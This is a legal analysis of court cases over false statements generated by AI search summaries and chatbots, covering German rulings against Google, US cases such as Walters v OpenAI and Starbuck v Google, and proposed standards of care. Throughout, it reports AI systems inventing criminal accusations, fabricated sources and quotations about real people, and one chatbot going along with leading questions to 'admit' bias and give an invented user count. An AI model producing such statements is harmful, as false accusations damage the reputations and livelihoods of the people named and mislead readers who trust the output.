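The ruling covers more than invented claims. Some of the accusations in the fifth row may have come from real customers, since Google had submitted reviews that described similar problems. The judges applied a rule from criminal libel law, under which whoever states a seriously damaging fact has to show that it is true. Reviews by unknown people were not enough, because review sites don't check what users post until someone complains. Google also could not avoid liability by pointing to the reviewers, because it had adopted their complaints by turning them into new sentences.

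An overview that accurately summarises a hundred bad reviews could therefore be unlawful if it states the complaints as facts and Google cannot prove them. The judges applied this rule to flat assertions in the first overview, such as that paid content is not unlocked. The second overview attributed some similar complaints to "many of those affected". Reporting what customers say would be easier to defend, at least if they really said it, but the judges did not discuss the difference.

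The publishers' challenge to the claim about the debt collector failed because their sworn statement did not mention it. They had to show that the claim was false because companies often use debt collectors and saying so does little harm.

The last claim should perhaps have succeeded. The judges said that neither overview contained the statement and that readers might at most infer it. But the first screenshot that LG München I reproduces ends with almost exactly those words. It warns users to be extremely careful with the shop because this is a known scheme that sells subscriptions in a dubious way and collects debts. The subject of that sentence is the scheme, not the publisher, which might explain the ruling, but the judges did not say so.

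All these findings are provisional. In interim proceedings, a party only has to make its case credible. On the central point, the publishers did this with a single sworn statement that they had no links with the other companies, and Google offered no specific rebuttal.

### An opinion without a believer

LG München I classified two of the banned statements as opinions, which German constitutional law protects more strongly than false statements of fact. It had to weigh them against the publishers' personality right. The court accepted that Google, although a foreign company, can rely on freedom of opinion. But it gave that freedom little weight because an algorithm had produced the opinions and they did not express any person's conviction. The court also considered offering AI search mainly a business activity and only secondarily, if at all, a contribution to public debate. The opinions'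 basis in false facts further reduced their protection.

The court thus held Google responsible for the overview as its own statement but gave it little of the protection that people get for their own opinions. Bruno L.'s case in Paris had ended in a similar way. The two findings are compatible, though they may seem inconsistent, because one concerns who controls the software and the other concerns what would be lost if a court restrained it. Banning an AI's mistaken assessment of a bookshop may deprive users of information, but it doesn't silence anyone the way banning a critic's honest opinion would. Users' interest in the information would have deserved more attention if the information had been true.

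### Why changing the text was not enough

By the hearing on 23 April, the two overviews had disappeared. Google said that machine learning had revised the text and that there was no longer any danger of repetition. The judges disagreed for two reasons. First, Google had not signed an undertaking backed by a penalty, which is the usual way to remove that danger in German law. It had also refused to give R.S. one in 2010. Second, even on Google's own account of its software, nobody could rule out that the same statements would come back.

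The law firm SKW Schwarz attributes this finding to what it calls the AI's "black box" character, but the court's reasoning was simpler. The overviews varied from one search to the next, so their absence on one day proved little about the next day. This variation had helped Google's system find the right answer, but it also meant Google could not promise that the system would keep giving that answer.

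If Google repeats a banned statement, it faces a fine of up to 250,000 euros for each breach, or detention of its managers if the fine goes unpaid. The injunction covers the statements as the two overviews presented them, whatever the search query. Google objected that the publishers' application did not name the search terms, but the judges thought it did not need to. They also refused to limit the injunction to Germany, because EU courts recognise each other's judgments.

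### The Digital Services Act and other European rules

Google could not rely on the Digital Services Act, the 2022 EU regulation that took over the E-Commerce Directive's protection for intermediaries. Under Article 6, a company that stores information supplied by its users is not liable for it until the company learns that the information is unlawful. LG München I held in one sentence that Article 6 did not apply because Google was not acting only as a host. The judges did not discuss which "user" could have supplied the overview, although that is the strongest reason for their conclusion. The person searching supplies a query, and the owners of the web pages have not asked Google to store a summary.

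The point made no difference to this injunction, because Article 6(4) expressly lets national courts order a company to end or prevent a violation even if the company is otherwise protected. The protection would matter in a claim for damages, which the publishers had not made.

Two other European laws did not affect the decision. The AI Act lets people complain to a supervisory authority but leaves their civil claims unchanged. The General Data Protection Regulation protects only individuals, so the publishers could not invoke it, though Jane Doe could. The judges noted that the regulation generally takes priority over national law where it applies. A court might therefore begin her case with her right to have inaccurate data about her erased, and might not follow every step of the Munich judgment.

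### A Berlin court sees only search results

On 1 June 2026 the Berlin Regional Court II ruled on Google's AI Overviews and on AI Mode, where users can ask Google's AI questions and follow-ups. In case 52 O 62/26, a seller of branded perfumes claimed that Google was infringing its trademarks. When users asked for "Duftzwillinge" (scent twins) of one of the company's perfumes, Google's AI listed cheaper imitations and linked to the sellers, sometimes below advertisements for similar products.

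LG Berlin II (2026) rejected the trademark claim. EU trademark law applies only to someone who uses a trademark in their own commercial communication and controls that use. The judges relied on *Google France*, the European ruling on advertising keywords, and concluded that Google had merely created the technical conditions for showing other people's content. The BGH had distinguished autocomplete from *Google France* in 2013. A claim under unfair competition law also failed, because a search engine and a perfume seller do not compete.

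The outcomes are easy to reconcile. A company can make a statement about a perfume without using the brand to sell anything, just as a newspaper can. The Berlin claimant also did not argue that the AI had invented something, and expressly did not rely on Google's failure to act after a complaint. SKW Schwarz therefore thinks the decisions need not conflict. On its reading, both courts asked whether the text looked like a way of presenting search results or like the provider's own statement, and the answer depended on the text.

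Some of the findings do conflict, however, because they concern the feature itself and not the particular text. The Berlin judges held that an ordinary user does not expect Google to create content of its own and understands that the AI summarises what it has found, even if it does not expressly refer to its sources. They also held that Google has no decisive influence on the content, which depends "exclusively" on which published information fits the query. The Munich court treated Google's control of the algorithms as a reason for holding it responsible.

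The Berlin court's account of the software, in which an overview depends only on what others have published, cannot explain the Munich case. There, the overview connected two publishers with companies that no linked page connected them with. The Berlin judges may be right about what users expect, but that expectation matters mainly when a court asks whether Google has adopted someone else's statement, and an invented statement has no other author. Berlin's reasoning helps Google most where an overview accurately repeats a false claim from a web page, but there it is in tension with the Munich court's treatment of the customer reviews.

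### Earlier rulings from Kiel, Hamburg and Frankfurt

Other German courts had already dealt with software-generated statements. In February 2024 the Kiel Regional Court ruled against a business-information website for wrongly reporting that a company faced deletion from the commercial register for lack of assets. The website's software had assigned an official notice to the wrong company. The operator pointed out that the process was fully automatic, but the court treated the operator as a direct infringer because it had chosen to publish information that way. The error was much like the one in Munich, though the software was not a chatbot.

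In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court issued an interim order against xAI after its chatbot Grok posted on the social network X that the campaign group Campact received money from taxpayers. The court held that xAI had adopted the statement by letting it appear on Grok's account. This was an easier case than one about an AI Overview would be, because the post appeared under an account name like any other author's.

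In the same month, the Frankfurt Regional Court rejected a claim over an AI Overview. A doctors' association objected to a summary about penis enlargement surgery and accused Google of abusing its market power. The judges accepted that false overviews could amount to such an abuse but did not consider this one false when read as a whole. They decided the case under competition law, so the ruling is of little help in determining who is responsible for an overview under the personality right.

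Rulings by courts in Kiel and Hamburg support the Munich court's view that a company is responsible for what its software publishes. Neither court is a higher court, and their rulings do not bind judges in Munich or Berlin.

### Google's appeal

Google said it would appeal. Its spokesperson told reporters that the company invests heavily in the quality of AI Overviews so that the vast majority of answers are accurate (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*). General accuracy is no defence to an injunction over a particular answer, although a low error rate could matter if a court had to decide whether Google had been careless. There seems to have been no appeal decision by early December 2026.

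An appeal would go to the Munich Higher Regional Court and no further, because German procedure doesn't allow appeals to the BGH over interim injunctions. The BGH could compare AI overviews with autocomplete suggestions only if someone brought a full lawsuit. R.S. had to bring one too, and the BGH ruled three years after his interim order.

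## How have courts in the United States and other common-law countries treated false chatbot statements?

By early December 2026, no common-law court appears to have held an AI company liable for a false statement about someone. The AI company won the only case known to have been decided on the evidence, which was in Georgia. Judges in Delaware and Illinois have since let claims against Google go ahead. Volokh had counted nine such lawsuits in the United States by July 2026, so the rulings come from a small sample.

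In the American autocomplete cases, the search companies relied heavily on Section 230, which protects them if someone else supplied the words. In the chatbot cases, the parties have mostly argued about whether readers believed the output and what the company knew.

### Walters v OpenAI: a reader who was not fooled

In 2023 the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group on whose board he sat. He supplied a link to the complaint, which ChatGPT said it could not open. After more requests it produced a summary, according to the ABA Journal. The summary included an accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host and spokesman for the foundation, had embezzled its money. ChatGPT had invented the accusation, although the lawsuit was real. Riehl worked this out within about an hour and a half and never published the accusation.

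Walters sued OpenAI. In January 2024, the Gwinnett County Superior Court let the case continue but gave no reasons in its *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint*. After the parties had gathered evidence, Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment on 19 May 2025, concluding that there was nothing for a jury to decide. Tedone (2026) notes in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* that any one of her three reasons would have been enough to defeat Walters's claim.

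The first reason was that the summary had no defamatory meaning. Under Georgia law, a statement can be defamatory only if readers could reasonably understand it as describing "actual facts about the plaintiff" (quoted in Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC*, 2025). Cason applied this test to a reasonable reader in Riehl's position, who would have known that ChatGPT could not open the link and had no information from the period when the lawsuit began. Riehl had seen OpenAI's general warnings about errors and had previously received what the order calls "flat-out fictional responses". Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* adds that he had a copy of the real complaint to check the summary against.

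This reasoning confuses what the words say with whether Riehl believed them. "Walters stands accused of embezzlement" is a statement of fact even to someone who knows it is false. A reader's disbelief would normally be a reason to award little or no money. Cason had some reason to focus on Riehl, because he was the only reader. But few people who ask a chatbot about a stranger sit on the board of the organisation concerned and have the court papers.

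Without those facts, OpenAI would have had to rely more on its warnings. Goldman observes in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that if general disclaimers are enough to prevent liability, there is no point in bringing such lawsuits. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, welcomed the ruling because it gives companies a reason to be open about their products' faults (AEI). That argument supports specific warnings better than general ones, because a message that ChatGPT cannot open a document lets the reader know which answer to distrust, while a line in the terms of use applies to every answer, correct or not.

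Cason's second reason was that OpenAI was not at fault. She classed Walters as a public figure, partly because his programme drew 1.2 million listeners per 15-minute segment. He therefore had to prove actual malice, the American term for knowing or reckless falsehood. OpenAI's expert testified that the company had made "industry-leading" efforts to reduce errors, and Walters did not rebut this.

Cason held that Walters would also have lost under negligence, which is easier to prove. Walters argued that OpenAI was careless to release ChatGPT knowing that it would make things up. Cason answered that this argument would make an AI company liable for every error, however careful it had been, which is strict liability rather than negligence. Walters had also produced no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done. A claimant with his own expert could still try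 to show that OpenAI had failed to take a sensible precaution.

The third reason was that Walters could not recover damages. He admitted in his deposition that the summary had caused him no loss, and he could not claim punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction. Courts sometimes presume that a libel has caused harm, but his admission ruled out that presumption. Even without the admission, he would have needed to prove actual malice to rely on it, because the matter was of public concern.

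Goldman thinks the case was so weak that it teaches little, and he is largely right. A trial court decided it, so the decision does not bind other courts. No reader believed the accusation against Walters, and he suffered no loss. It also was not a case in which ChatGPT repeated the story after Walters had warned OpenAI. Robby Starbuck, by contrast, says he warned the companies he sued.

### Starbuck's settlement with Meta

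Starbuck, who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, sued Meta in April 2025 because its chatbot had generated the false claim that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. He said the chatbot kept generating the claim after he had repeatedly told Meta about it. They settled in August 2025. The full terms are secret, but Quinn Emanuel reports that Meta agreed to hire him as a consultant on political bias in its AI.

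The settlement shows that such a claim can give a plaintiff bargaining power. But it is weak evidence of what the law is, because no judge ruled on the claim and Meta may have settled for reasons unrelated to its chances in court.

### Starbuck v Google: 22 statements and a lenient test

Starbuck sued Google in Delaware for $15 million on 22 October 2025, according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*. The complaint lists 22 outputs from Google's AI products, which, among other things, falsely described him as a sex offender with a criminal record, invented an ex-wife who had accused him of abuse, and put him at the Capitol riot. He says the products also invented the sources they cited. Google has not argued that any of the 22 statements is true.

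All 22 statements at issue in Starbuck's lawsuit date from between 14 August and 17 October 2025, long after Google had merged Bard, an earlier chatbot, into Gemini. Starbuck mentions Bard's earlier statements only as evidence that Google knew it had a problem. Google's spokesman nevertheless said that the lawsuit mostly concerned Bard's hallucinations, and that the company had dealt with them in 2023. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) likewise says Google could be liable for Bard's results.

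By his account, the warnings began in December 2023, when he complained on the social network X and tagged Google and its chief executive. A Google employee contacted him the same day. In February 2024 she wrote that she had tried to help but failed, and that she had resigned. Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and the first of the 22 statements appeared two days after the second.

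Google asked the court to dismiss *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, and Judge Adams refused on 24 July (Adams, 2026). At this stage, a Delaware judge assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true and asks only whether he could conceivably win. Judge Adams noted that federal courts apply a stricter test. She wrote that she did not need a "deep dive" into the new questions about AI, and in much of her opinion she says only that something is possible.

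#### Did anybody else read it?

Starbuck had to allege that someone else received the statements. Google told the court that he had deliberately misused its tools to make them hallucinate and had not named "a single person who was actually misled", according to Brittain (2025) in *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit*. If Starbuck typed all the prompts and nobody else saw the answers, his claim should fail, whether or not he was trying to make the chatbot hallucinate.

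He described two strangers who approached him in 2025. One asked about assault allegations that a Google AI tool had mentioned, and the other believed he had been at the Capitol. Adams held that he did not have to name them yet. His lawyer conceded at the hearing that she would eventually have to find them so they could testify.

He also alleged that Google's AI had "admitted" sending false statements about him to 2,843,917 different users. Google replied that he could not call the AI a habitual liar and then rely on its statements about itself. Adams thought it at least possible that the AI tracks its users and had counted them correctly, and she inferred that some of those users had received some of the 22 statements.

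The figure has almost no value as evidence unless Google's records confirm it. When asked how many people it has misled, a language model can invent an exact-looking number, just as it can invent a press quotation. But Google should have records of what its products showed users, and Starbuck can now ask for them. The refusal to dismiss is therefore valuable to him even if the number is fictitious.

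#### Disclaimers and the Georgia ruling

Google relied on *Walters* to argue that nobody could reasonably have believed the statements, because its products warn users about mistakes. Adams distinguished that case mainly because Cason had decided it after seeing the evidence. Starbuck's complaint did not mention any disclaimer. Google had not shown what warning appeared, how prominent it was or whether the people who read about Starbuck saw it, and Adams declined to assume any of this.

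She also said that Delaware law does not require that a reader believed the statement, only that a reader would understand it as defamatory. This conflicts with *Walters*, at least as Google presented that case, and the conflict would remain after the evidence is in. If Riehl had read the false summary in Delaware, his scepticism alone would not have defeated the claim.

#### What did Google know?

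The parties agreed, for the motion, that Starbuck is a public figure and must prove actual malice. When the defendant is a company, the plaintiff must show that the people responsible for the publication acted with actual malice. This rule suits a newspaper, where a reporter and an editor handle the story. Nobody at Google handled the statements about Starbuck before users saw them, so a court has to decide who counts as responsible.

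Starbuck's best evidence is his letters to Google's legal department. Google objected that he had not described their contents and had sent them to lawyers instead of engineers. Adams replied that the letters might have identified the same 22 statements and might have reached the people who police the AI's output, since she would not rule out that the legal department includes such people.

The letters predate all 22 statements, so they could have identified those statements only if the AI had generated the same claims before. That is plausible for the story about the Capitol, which appears four times on the list, but less so for the last item, an invented shooting dated 17 October. A company can learn which words to remove from a complaint about the search suggestion "jane doe fraud", but it can't obviously learn from a complaint about one crime invented by its chatbot that the chatbot will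 invent another. Enough complaints about the same man, however, would give the company reason to expect more inventions about him.

The timing does help Starbuck in another way. As Quinn Emanuel notes, courts usually judge fault at the moment of publication, so a complaint the next day does not make a newspaper's honest error malicious. But a chatbot writes a new answer each time someone asks, so every answer after the complaint is a new publication, made when the company has already received the complaint.

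Starbuck's other evidence is weaker. He says Google's AI "admitted" to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Adams called the theory "sensational" but would not dismiss it before either side had produced evidence. In *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, Calvert (2026) singles out Starbuck's use of the chatbot's own statements as evidence against Google as the striking feature of the case. Google said Starbuck must have obtained the answer with manipulative prompts. He may not have needed them, because chatbots often agree with whatever a question implies.

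Adams also counted the invented sources in his favour, since courts treat fabrication as a sign of malice. This makes sense for human writers, because a reporter who makes up a source knows that it is made up. But a language model can invent a source without anyone at the company knowing, a difference she did not discuss.

Finally, Google argued that Starbuck had not alleged the kind of damage that Tennessee, his home state, requires. Adams held that his fear of attack, given death threats and the murder of another political commentator, was enough even under Tennessee law, so she did not have to choose between Tennessee's rules and Delaware's.

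Google had agreed to assume, for this motion only, that AI output can be defamatory, so the court did not decide whether it can. The court also did not decide how much a disclaimer matters or whose knowledge counts as Google's.

### Keene v Google: the disclaimer again

Two months later, a federal judge in Illinois reached a similar result. James Keene, a former FBI operative who inspired the television series *Black Bird*, says that in May 2025 Google's AI Overviews described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women, and that one overview cited a Wikipedia article that did not say so. Google argued that its overviews were starting points for research, not statements of fact, and pointed to a notice that AI "may include mistakes".

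In September 2026 Judge Thomas Durkin let part of the case proceed, holding that the parties disputed whether any disclaimer had appeared, according to *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) from Bot Mutiny, a website that follows AI litigation. The ruling leaves open what would happen if Google proved that every reader saw a disclaimer.

Keene, like Starbuck, must prove actual malice. In his amended complaint of 14 October, he says he complained three times in mid-2025 and Google privately apologised for what it called an unknown error. He then lists new statements from 2026. The most damaging for Google is an overview dated 15 June, which again said he was serving a life sentence. If that is right, Google repeated a specific falsehood about a year after acknowledging it, and Keene does not need a jury to infer the company's knowledge from letters about something else.

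The other new statements help him less. One calls him a "former drug-dealing kingpin", which he denies, but "kingpin" is partly a matter of description, and his complaints in 2025 were about the murders.

### Wolf River and Battle: stronger facts, no ruling

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in March 2025. An AI Overview had included the false claim that the state's attorney general was suing the company for deceptive practices. Wolf River says the linked sources did not mention such a lawsuit. If so, the overview contained an accusation that was not in its sources, as in the Munich case.

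Unlike Walters, Wolf River also says it lost business, with customers cancelling contracts worth hundreds of thousands of dollars after reading the overview. A customer who cancels has plainly taken the overview as fact, despite the disclaimer. The company claims $110 million to $210 million in total, far more than the cancellations it has documented, so it could win on liability and still recover much less than it wants. If the court treats it as a private claimant, it may also have to prove only negligence to recover its actual losses.

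So far the judges have ruled only on which court should hear the case. Google moved it to federal court but missed a deadline, and in January 2026 the federal judge sent it back to Minnesota state court. The case was still at the pre-trial stage in early 2026, and there seems to have been no decision on the defamation claim since.

Jeffery Battle's case against Microsoft would have raised a more difficult question. He is an aerospace educator, and a different man, Jeffrey Battle, pleaded guilty to conspiring against the United States. The AI summary in Microsoft's search engine Bing introduced the educator and continued, "However, Battle was sentenced to eighteen years in prison". Each statement was true of one of the men, but the word "however" made both appear to describe the same person.

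Judge Sutton did not have to decide a situation close to this one in O'Kroley's case, where the misleading ellipsis in a Google snippet came from another website. In Battle's case, Microsoft's own software made the misleading connection. But in October 2024 the court ordered Battle to take the dispute to arbitration, a private process that rarely produces a published decision.

| Case | Who read the false statement? | What has a court decided? | Latest known position |
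|---|---|---|---|
| Walters v OpenAI, Georgia | One journalist, who did not believe it | No defamatory meaning, no fault and no damages | OpenAI won in May 2025 |
| Starbuck v Meta | Users of Meta's chatbot, he says | Nothing | Settled in August 2025 |
| Starbuck v Google, Delaware | Two strangers and many other users, he says | He could conceivably win | Allowed to proceed in July 2026 |
| Keene v Google, Illinois | Several people named in his complaint | Part of the claim may proceed | Amended complaint in October 2026 |
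| Wolf River v Google, Minnesota | Customers who then cancelled, it says | Only that the case belongs in a state court | Returned to state court in January 2026 |
| Battle v Microsoft, Maryland | Bing users, he says | Only that the dispute belongs in arbitration | Sent to arbitration in October 2024 |

### Why have defendants not relied on Section 230?

Google used Section 230 to defeat Obado's complaint about suggested search terms, but the statute seems to have played no part in the leading chatbot cases. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) in *Walters* argued about meaning, fault and damages, and Cason ruled on those points. Google's three arguments against Starbuck did not include Section 230, and Adams's opinion does not mention it. No American court appears to have decided whether the statute protects an AI company against a defamation claim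 over text its model generated.

Most scholars doubt that Section 230 protects chatbot output, because it covers only information that someone else provided. When ChatGPT accused Walters of embezzlement, Riehl had asked for a summary of a lawsuit that contained no such charge. It is hard to name anyone except OpenAI who could have provided the accusation. Under the material contribution test from the Roommates.com case, the model contributed everything that made the summary defamatory.

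A defendant could argue that a model only rearranges what it learned from other people's writing, but that argument would also protect human journalists, who learn from other people's writing too. The defence is stronger when an AI Overview accurately repeats a web page's false claim. Battle's case lies in between, because other people had written both biographies but the harm came from combining them.

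Quinn Emanuel describes Section 230's application to AI-generated text as unsettled. *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (Bloomberg Government, 2025), by White & Case lawyers T. Markus Funk and Hope Anderson, is less accurate in listing a narrowing of Section 230 among the trends in this field. Courts do distinguish between hosting content and helping to create it, but they developed that distinction in cases about websites and their users.

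The companies also have tactical reasons to avoid the argument. Losing it would give every later claimant a ruling to cite, and they have had other defences to try first. The argument is also hard to reconcile with a free-speech defence. In *Moody v NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that the constitution protects a platform's choices about how to present other people's speech. The Third Circuit relied on that ruling when it denied TikTok the protection of Section 230, and an AI company that called its model's answers its own protected expression would risk the same result. A company could still raise the argument in a later case.

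In 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to exclude generative AI from Section 230. It did not become law, and no later statute appears to have settled whether Section 230 covers generative AI.

If Section 230 does not apply, neither does the *Zeran* rule, and complaints to the company matter much more in American cases about chatbot statements than they did for autocomplete suggestions. Starbuck and Keene are using their complaints to Google as the main evidence of what it knew.

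### Did anyone cite the autocomplete cases?

Adams's opinion in *Starbuck* cites no autocomplete ruling, and the published accounts of *Walters* and *Keene* do not mention one. The Munich court, by contrast, compared AI Overviews with autocomplete suggestions in detail.

There are good reasons for the difference. The Hong Kong and Australian judges had to decide whether a search company publishes what its software displays. In *Starbuck*, Google disputed publication on the ground that nobody else had received the statements, so Adams did not need those rulings. The clearest American authority, *Obado*, rests on Section 230, so Google would gain little from citing it without raising a Section 230 defence.

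### Claims in Australia, Ireland, Canada and India

Claimants in other common-law countries do not face the American rules on actual malice, and Section 230 does not protect companies in those countries' courts. Even so, those courts have not issued a judgment on a chatbot's output comparable to the Munich ruling.

The first complaint to attract attention came from Brian Hood, the mayor of Hepburn Shire in the Australian state of Victoria. He had helped to expose a bribery scandal at a banknote-printing company owned by Australia's central bank. ChatGPT gave users the false answer that he had gone to prison for taking part in it. In March 2023 his lawyers sent OpenAI a concerns notice, the formal complaint that Australian law requires before a defamation claim. He later dropped the matter without suing, so no court considered it. He would have had a strong argument that the answer's meaning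 was defamatory, because it described a whistleblower as a criminal. Proving serious harm might have been harder, since he would have needed evidence of how many people had received the answer.

In 2023 Microsoft's news portal MSN displayed an article about an Irish broadcaster's trial for sexual misconduct under a photograph of Dave Fanning, another Irish broadcaster, who had nothing to do with the case. The article came from BNN Breaking, a news site that reportedly used AI to rewrite other outlets' stories. Fanning sued Microsoft and BNN Breaking in the Irish High Court, and no judgment seems to have followed. His claim differs from the chatbot cases it is often listed with, because MSN showed every reader the same finished article from another publisher. A court could decide it much as it would a case about a newspaper and its distributor, without ruling on a chatbot's answers.

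The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has better evidence of harm than Hood, because he can point to readers who believed the false statement and to a booking he lost because of it. In December 2025 a First Nation in Nova Scotia cancelled his concert after a Google AI Overview wrongly described him as a sex offender, apparently by confusing him with another man. The community later apologised to him. In Canada's common-law provinces, a claimant does not generally have to prove fault, and the defendant has to prove truth. Google's efforts to reduce errors would therefore matter much less there than OpenAI's did in Georgia. No court appears to have ruled on MacIsaac's claim yet.

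In India, the news agency ANI sued OpenAI in the Delhi High Court in November 2024, alleging, among other things, that ChatGPT attributed invented material to it, including an interview with a politician that never took place. Quinn Emanuel reports that the case also covers copyright, that music companies and publishers have asked to join it, and that OpenAI disputes the court's jurisdiction. The case was still pending in early 2026. ANI's complaint resembles that of Binns, the Oxford professor whom a website falsely quoted on Hagrid, because both object to statements falsely attributed to them rather than accusations against them. A false quotation can damage a news agency whose customers pay for accuracy, but a court would first have to find that it made readers think less of ANI.

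## What standard of care could the law demand of AI companies?

Mark Walters lost his defamation case against OpenAI in Georgia partly because he had no evidence of what a careful AI company would have done differently. No court appears to have set a standard of care for AI companies yet. Scholars have proposed several, mostly borrowed from older law, which differ mainly in who bears the harm a false answer does before anyone complains.

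### Five rules applied to one false sentence

Suppose again that a newspaper correctly reported the builder John Roe's fraud conviction and mentioned that the architect Jane Doe had testified against him. On 1 June an AI search summary states that Doe was convicted of fraud and links to the report. A client reads the summary and gives a job worth $10,000 to another architect. Doe discovers the summary on 15 June and complains to the operator the same day. The summary is still appearing on 1 July, when she loses a second client.

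Under any rule, she has to show that the sentence refers to her, damages her reputation and reached somebody else. The table lists what else she would have to show.

| Rule | What else must she prove? | When does the operator's duty begin? | Who bears the loss of the first client? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability only after notice | She identified the statement and the operator did not act within a reasonable time | On 15 June | Jane Doe |
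| Duty to check output against its sources | The summary does not match the report | Before the summary appears | The operator, if a comparison would have caught the error |
| Negligence in design or testing | The operator left out a precaution that a reasonable company would have taken, and it would have prevented the error | During design and testing | Jane Doe, unless the operator was careless |
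| Design defect | A better design was available and would have prevented the error | When the operator releases the product | Jane Doe, unless there was a better design |
| Strict liability | Nothing about the operator's conduct | When the summary appears | The operator |

The second client's case is easier. By 1 July the operator has had two weeks to compare one sentence with one article, and under most of these rules it would have to pay. The choice of rule matters mainly for the first client.

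German courts apply a notice rule to autocomplete suggestions. In the United States, Volokh tentatively derives one from the actual malice test, because refusing to act after hearing about a particular falsehood might count as actual malice. He thinks companies would in practice need a "notice-and-blocking" system, loosely modelled on how websites take down pirated material. He would require only reasonable steps to block the statement.

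Lidsky and Daves argue in *Inevitable Errors* that the law should leave "breathing space" for hallucinations. They would treat an AI company as a distributor of information, like a bookseller, if it warned users how common and risky hallucinations are and kept search records for a limited time so that victims could prove harm. Those records would help Jane Doe, who may otherwise never learn why the first client went elsewhere. But a distributor is normally liable only if it knew or had reason to know of the defamatory content, so she might prove her loss and still be unable to recover damages.

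A duty to check AI summaries against their sources, which the Munich judges thought Google could do, would be the simplest for a plaintiff to enforce, because she could compare the summary with the article. A court would still have to decide whether an operator is liable when its check misses an error. If the law requires only a reasonable check, the standard is a form of negligence, but if the comparison has to be right, the operator is strictly liable for everything its model adds. Neither version helps a plaintiff when the source is false or there is no source.

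### When is it careless to leave out a precaution?

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed that a defendant is negligent for not taking a precaution if its burden (B) is less than the probability of harm without it (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L. Judges rarely put numbers into the formula, but we can use invented ones to illustrate what the two sides would have to argue about.

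Suppose an operator displays 10 million summaries about private individuals a year, and 1 in 10,000 contains a false accusation, for a total of 1,000. If 1 in 20 of these costs the victim money, $10,000 on average, the expected loss is $500,000 a year. The operator could automatically compare each summary with its source pages for 2 cents a summary, which would catch 800 of the false accusations. Rechecking every summary with a second model would cost another 3 cents each and catch 150 more.

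| Invented figures, per year | Comparison with sources | Second model, in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Burden | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| False accusations prevented | 800 | 150 |
| Losses prevented (1 in 20) | 40 | 7.5 |
| Harm avoided at $10,000 per loss | $400,000 | $75,000 |
| Is it negligent to leave it out? | Yes | No |

Small changes in the figures can reverse the result for the comparison with sources. If the average loss is $4,000, the check avoids only $160,000 of harm, less than its burden, and the operator may leave it out. Checks also hold back some accurate text. If this one suppresses 50,000 correct summaries a year, each worth $5 to users, the burden rises to $450,000, which again exceeds the harm avoided.

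Strict liability would not lead this operator to buy the second model either, because the model would cost $300,000 and avoid only $75,000 in liability. With the comparison in place, 200 false accusations still get through, and 10 of them cause losses totaling $100,000. Victims bear those losses under negligence, but strict liability would shift them to the operator. Victims would also no longer have to prove figures that come largely from the operator's own records.

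Binns and Edwards note that English libel law already comes close to strict liability. An AI company that counted as the author of a false summary could not defend itself in England by proving it had tested its model carefully.

Where negligence is the test, companies will point to what their competitors do, as OpenAI did when it offered evidence of its "industry-leading" efforts in the Walters case. That evidence is relevant but should not be decisive. Dickinson quotes Hand's warning in another case that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting available devices. If no AI company checked its summaries against their sources, even the best of them could be negligent.

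### Pricing a lost reputation

The loss is the hardest figure in the formula to estimate. A client who reads that an architect is a fraudster usually hires someone else and gives no reason. The harm may take years to appear, and some of it, such as a neighbour's suspicion, has no market price. Awards over suggestions and search results have ranged from one euro in France to 200,000 dollars in Australia. The cases differed in law and seriousness, but a company trying to predict the cost of a false accusation would learn little from them.

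The common law traditionally dealt with this by letting juries presume some damage, but that presumption may be weakening in the United States. In Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, John Goldberg's review of Volokh's work cites a 2023 draft of an influential restatement of American law. Under the draft, claimants who could once have relied on the presumption would get only nominal damages if they had no specific evidence of harm.

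According to Goldberg, a private individual who can prove that an employer turned her down after reading a hallucination has a strong claim. One who learns from a friend that a certain question produces a false accusation, but doesn't know who else has seen it, will struggle to recover much. He expects prominent disclaimers to make judges more sceptical about causation and damages, even where the disclaimers do not defeat liability. If most victims are in the second position, companies will pay for only a fraction of the harm, and they will weigh the cost of precautions against that fraction.

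### Better designs

Dickinson applies design-defect reasoning to defamation. Under his approach, an AI company is liable if it published a false statement because its product's design was defective. A design is not defective if no better one was available at the time. Even then, the company becomes liable if it learns of the statement and keeps publishing it after having a chance to correct it. Jane Doe would therefore recover for her second client even if no better design was available, and for the first if she could identify one.

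He presents this as an application of existing law. In his article, he argues against special legislation for AI, which he thinks would soon be out of date and would suit large companies. His argument that courts can handle these claims is persuasive, but he gives less guidance on how good a design has to be, because "superior" hides the trade-off between errors and usefulness that Hand's formula makes explicit.

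*More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, a post on Volokh's blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, gives examples of precautions a claimant might propose. A program could check that a quotation exists before attributing it to anyone, or stop using quotation marks outside fiction, because readers take them to mean that the words are real. It could also recheck accusations before showing them to the user. Volokh asked ChatGPT-4 which American law professors had been convicted of crimes, and it named one who had supposedly faced plagiarism allegations. When he asked for more detail, it withdrew the claim and apologised. One retraction does not show that rechecking is reliable, however, because a model may also withdraw true statements.

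Volokh adds that a court could ask whether the company considered the risk at all. He found that OpenAI's 100-page report on GPT-4 in March 2023 discussed hate speech, self-harm and illegal content but never mentioned libel, defamation or reputation. A claimant can find such evidence more easily than an alternative design, but it cannot by itself show that a precaution would have worked.

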